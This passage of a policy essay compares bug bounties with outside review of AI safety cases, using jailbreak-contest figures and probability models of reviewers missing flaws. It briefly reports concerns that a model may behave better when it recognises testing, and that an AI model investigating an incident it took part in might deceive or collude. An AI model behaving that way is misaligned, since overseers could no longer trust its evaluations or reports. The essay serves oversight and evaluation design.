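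New laws will add to the demand. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Illinois will require developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months.

### How success is spread in safety bounties and contests

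Safety bounties usually pay for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer a request its safeguards should block. The top reward is for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question in a fixed list.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives figures for two attempts to find a universal jailbreak. In the first, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype, an average of about 16 hours each. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one, but nobody succeeded.

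In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved system to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them, counting a team of two as one, passed all eight levels. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, and another came close. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including $25,000 for the two who hadn't won an advertised prize.

The winners were 1.2% of the participants and received all of the money. Averaged over all participants' hours, the prizes come to about $15 an hour. The true success rate may be lower, because the participant count of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first level, so it probably leaves out anyone who tried that level and failed.

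Other contests had easier tasks or more ways to succeed:

| Contest | People | Result | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype | 183 active | no universal jailbreak | up to $15,000 offered |
| Anthropic, public demo | 339 | 4 passed every level | $55,000 paid |
| Agent contest, March to April 2025 | — | — | $171,800 pool |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box, September 2025 | 504 registered, 217 active | about 34% of active players solved the last task | — |
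| Prompt injection contest | 464 | 8,648 successes in 67,634 submissions | — |

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the HackerOne contest. About 98% of active players completed the introductory task, but only about 74 people solved the last one. How common skill looks therefore depends on how hard the task is.

The prompt injection figures from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) average about 19 successes per participant, but the average would be the same if 50 people had 173 each and everyone else had none. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the agent contest, whose organisers gave prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. Those rules would favour a few very active people, as bug bounties do.

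OpenAI has published less about its results. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for five biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private program and doubled the reward. Applicants must describe their experience and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI didn't report in the announcement how many people had taken part or won.

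These contests test the ability to defeat a safeguard, which is only one of the skills a critic needs. Someone who is excellent at finding jailbreaks may be poor at judging whether a set of tests supports a company's conclusion. No contest has measured how that ability is distributed.

### What happens when the best critic leaves

An invented example shows what depending on one person could mean. Suppose 13 critics review a safety case that contains a serious flaw. The best has a 50% chance of catching it, two good critics have a 30% chance each, and ten weaker critics have a 3% chance each. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

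0.5 × 0.7² × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.18

Without the best critic, the first factor disappears and the chance doubles to 36%. The table shows how much each group contributes:

| Critics reviewing the case | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 18.1% |
| All except the ten weaker critics | 24.5% |
| All except one good critic | 25.8% |
| All except the best critic | 36.1% |

Losing all ten weaker critics does slightly less damage than losing one good critic. To make up for the best critic, the review would need about 23 more weak ones, since solving 0.97ⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 22.8.

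Recruiting 23 people to review a confidential safety case is much harder than recruiting 23 for a bug bounty. A public bounty program can admit people with almost no effort or expense until they start sending reports. Each safety case reviewer needs clearance, access and answers to questions, and the developer has to respond to every objection, including the mistaken ones.

### Why critics may miss the same flaws

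The calculation assumes that one critic's failure says nothing about whether the others will also fail. In practice, people with the same training, tools or employer tend to overlook the same things. The next table keeps each person's individual chance of catching a flaw unchanged, but drops the assumption of independence in three ways:

| Assumption | All 13 critics | Best critic leaves | Best critic leaves, 23 weaker ones join |
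|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is independent | 18% | 36% | 18% |
| Weaker critics can recognise only 30% of flaws | 20% | 39% | 35% |
| Weaker critics all catch exactly the same flaws | 24% | 48% | 48% |
| Nobody can see a fifth of the flaws | 28% | 41% | 29% |

In the second row, each weaker critic catches 10% of the flaws they can recognise, which is still 3% of all flaws. If the best critic left, even an unlimited number of weaker critics would miss 34% of flaws. In the third row, extra people don't help. In the last row, they can replace the best critic almost completely, but any number of critics would still miss at least 20% of flaws.

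Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that many evaluators share social networks and schools of thought with company employees and warned of an ideological "monoculture".

A shared employer can have a similar effect. Anthropic cited a survey of 16 employees as evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. None thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR pointed out that the follow-up may have put pressure on them, though they may also have misunderstood the question at first. Either way, the survey is weaker evidence than it would be if the 16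 people were independent of each other.

Critics can also share tools. According to Ottenheimer, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents with help from an OpenAI model that had taken part in it, and METR acknowledged that its methods were not robust to deception by that model. METR advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews and have people check their judgements, because a single model might miss something important or collude.

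The evidence inside a safety case can overlap too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example and lists possible defeaters, including that two separate claims rely on the same indirect method of testing. If that method is unreliable, both claims lose their support, however many people have checked the rest of the argument.

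A developer could estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by giving the same safety case to two reviewers who don't communicate. Suppose one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same. If they find flaws independently, the total is about 10 × 8 / 4, or 20, of which they have found 14 and missed six. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the true total is higher. The developer could measure each reviewer's success rate more directly by planting a few errors in a draft.

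### Where the comparison with bug bounties holds

Among the ways to check AI safety claims, safety bounties are the most like bug bounties. Few people succeed at the hardest tasks, and most of the searching earns nothing. Anthropic found the hours that 183 people spent on its prototype useful, and cited them as evidence that the system was robust. But people have little reason to repeat such a search if they are paid only for success.

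Discoveries in a bug bounty fall after launch partly because researchers may choose to leave. In safety bounties, attention also moves to new models, but often because the developer changes which model is covered. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), two months later, covered only GPT-5. The GPT-5.5 program opened in April 2026, and on July 27 OpenAI replaced that model with GPT-5.6.

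Outside evaluators follow a similar schedule. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the current standard as assessing one model's risks when it is released publicly. METR argues for periodically assessing a whole company instead, and in early 2026 it did this with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Neglecting older claims matters more because developers reuse earlier conclusions in new safety cases, so a mistake about one model can carry over to its successors. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it was similar to Opus 4.5. METR thought the changes between the two might be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one.

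An old safety claim can also become false even if the model doesn't change. METR wanted Anthropic's case to state explicitly that it assumed no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. One new customer could make that assumption false. By contrast, an old program that is otherwise unchanged usually becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws.

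### Where it breaks down

A company can usually settle a dispute about a software flaw by repeating the attack, but an objection to an argument can rarely be tested that way. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, yet they disagreed about how well the evidence supported this. METR's main concern was that a model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. Two competent reviewers could agree that this might happen and still disagree about how much it weakened the case.

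Jailbreaks can be checked only partly by automated tools. In Anthropic's public demo, an automated grader scored the answers, but Anthropic still had to decide whether each of the four successful methods was universal.

Critics of a safety case also depend more on the developer for access. Anyone can look for flaws in Firefox, but METR needed Anthropic to share five passages left out of its public report and to answer questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems. METR carried out the first assessment from inside a company in March 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

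Developers who set the terms of access can limit what a critic finds. Ottenheimer reports that METR's first two visits to OpenAI after the agent incident relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and that the full set was available only on the third visit. People who test models without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that this has led to calls for a safe harbour to protect them. A safe harbour would make it easier to report flaws in public models, but would not give anyone access to internal evidence.

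In both bug bounties and safety case reviews, the company under review may judge the objections, but it has more at stake with a safety case. A company that accepts a software flaw usually has to pay a bounty and fix the flaw, while accepting a decisive objection to a safety case could delay a major product. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, but it only had METR reword one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

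The number of findings also means less in a safety case, because one decisive objection can defeat a conclusion that might survive a hundred small ones. METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests weakened three of the eight arguments about specific kinds of sabotage. How much an objection damages a case depends on how the case is structured. Many objections to the worked example above would be fatal if the case relied only on the model's inability to cause harm, but they matter less because it also relies on safeguards.

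This makes a few critics better at rejecting a bad safety case than at repairing one. Suppose a case has three decisive flaws, and the 13 critics have the same independent chances of catching each one:

| Outcome | All 13 critics | Best critic leaves |
|---|---|---|
| They catch at least one flaw | 99% | 95% |
| They catch all three | 55% | 26% |

The group would almost certainly find a reason to reject the case even without its best critic. But losing that critic matters a lot if the developer fixes only the flaws the group found and then releases the model.

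### Remedies with some evidence from bug bounties

Some evidence supports retainers and grants. Google's December 2024 grant showed that guaranteed pay can direct skilled people to a chosen target. Higher rewards may also attract a few very productive newcomers, as Wang and colleagues found.

A critic on a retainer from a developer may hesitate to raise an objection that would end the contract. METR accepts donations but takes no money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free access to their models. Its finances therefore depend less on developers' approval, but its research still needs their cooperation.

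Companies could also pay researchers for documented searches, even when they find nothing. Google already does this for software through its research grants, though the benefits remain unclear. The case for such payments is stronger in safety reviews, where the absence of objections is often part of the evidence that a system is safe.

Suppose a safety case has a 50% chance of containing a certain flaw. If all 13 critics in the earlier example search and find nothing, the chance falls to 15% (0.181/1.181). If the best critic doesn't take part and the other 12 find nothing, it falls only to 27% (0.361/1.361). A statement that outside experts found no problem is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who looked, for how long and with what access.

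Paying by the hour would tempt some people to exaggerate their effort. Agreeing on a plan in advance and recording what each person tried would help. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators record their questions and methods before testing begins, and that "insufficient evidence" count as a valid result. Allowing that result would also stop a developer from benefiting when it withholds information.

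Bug bounties offer mixed evidence on training newcomers. Many researchers leave within a year, but some improve quickly with experience. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents named limited access to AI training or resources as an obstacle to using AI tools. Google ran a security workshop for students in Mexico City in 2025, but it hasn't reported how many went on to find flaws.

The calculation gives a reason to train a few people intensively. Doubling the success rate of all ten weaker critics from 3% to 6% would cut the chance of missing the flaw from 18% to 13%. Raising one of them to 30% would have almost the same effect. So an apprenticeship with a leading evaluator may be worth as much as a short course for many people, although it takes up the leading evaluator's time.

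A larger and more varied group could still find problems that specialists overlook. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise in late 2024 that was open to non-specialists and enrolled 457 people. Such groups seem best suited to checking how a model treats different users, and are less likely to help with confidential claims about sabotage.

AI systems have the best record of any new kind of critic, but mainly on software. They have found serious flaws in code that people had checked for years, and someone can confirm those flaws by running the code. Their value as critics of arguments is less certain. METR found in early 2026 that AI agents were much weaker at tasks involving strategic judgement than at tasks where progress was easy to verify, though newer models may do better.

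An AI critic that caught 30% of flaws, independently of everyone else, would cut the share of flaws missed from 18% to 13%. A hundred copies of it with the same blind spots would catch no additional flaws. Developers should therefore use models from different companies and test them on safety cases with known mistakes. A model that helped write a safety case, or is the subject of one, shouldn't be its only AI critic.

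### Remedies that are still conjecture

Reserving some reviewers for older claims would keep new releases from drawing all of them away, but no bounty program has shown that assigning people to neglected targets works. Maillart and colleagues suggested directing newcomers to older programs but did not test the idea. A developer could set aside a fifth of its review budget for older claims that newer safety cases still rely on, then compare how many serious objections reviewers raise per hour on those claims and on new ones.

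Reviewers could avoid repeating every old test by first checking whether the facts behind a claim have changed, such as who uses the model and what it can access. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting evaluators examined, and that a changed system needs a new review.

Rotating reviewers could bring in people with different blind spots. The Chromium records support this indirectly, since researchers there seldom found the same flaws. But rotation also loses knowledge of a company's systems, and it does little if every replacement comes from the same professional circle. Adding one new person to an experienced team would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole team. The exercise at OpenAI mixed employers by pairing people from METR and Redwood Research.

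Independent judges would deal with the developer's conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that could make binding decisions about access, and a separate panel of evaluators to give a second opinion on disputed findings. A common fund would pay the panel, and no one on it could have taken part in the original review. They adapted the panel from British financial regulation, where the regulator can require an independent expert to examine a firm.

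Bounty platforms already mediate some disputes, but nobody has measured whether this makes verdicts more accurate. The apparent bias towards researchers with high reputations suggests that outside judges may also give too much weight to familiar names. Hiding critics' identities from them would reduce that risk, though in such a small field they might often guess who wrote an objection.

A panel of independent judges would also use up scarce expertise. If only ten people can assess a technical claim and three must sit on the panel, seven are left to look for flaws. The panel should therefore meet only when a dispute could change the decision to release a model.
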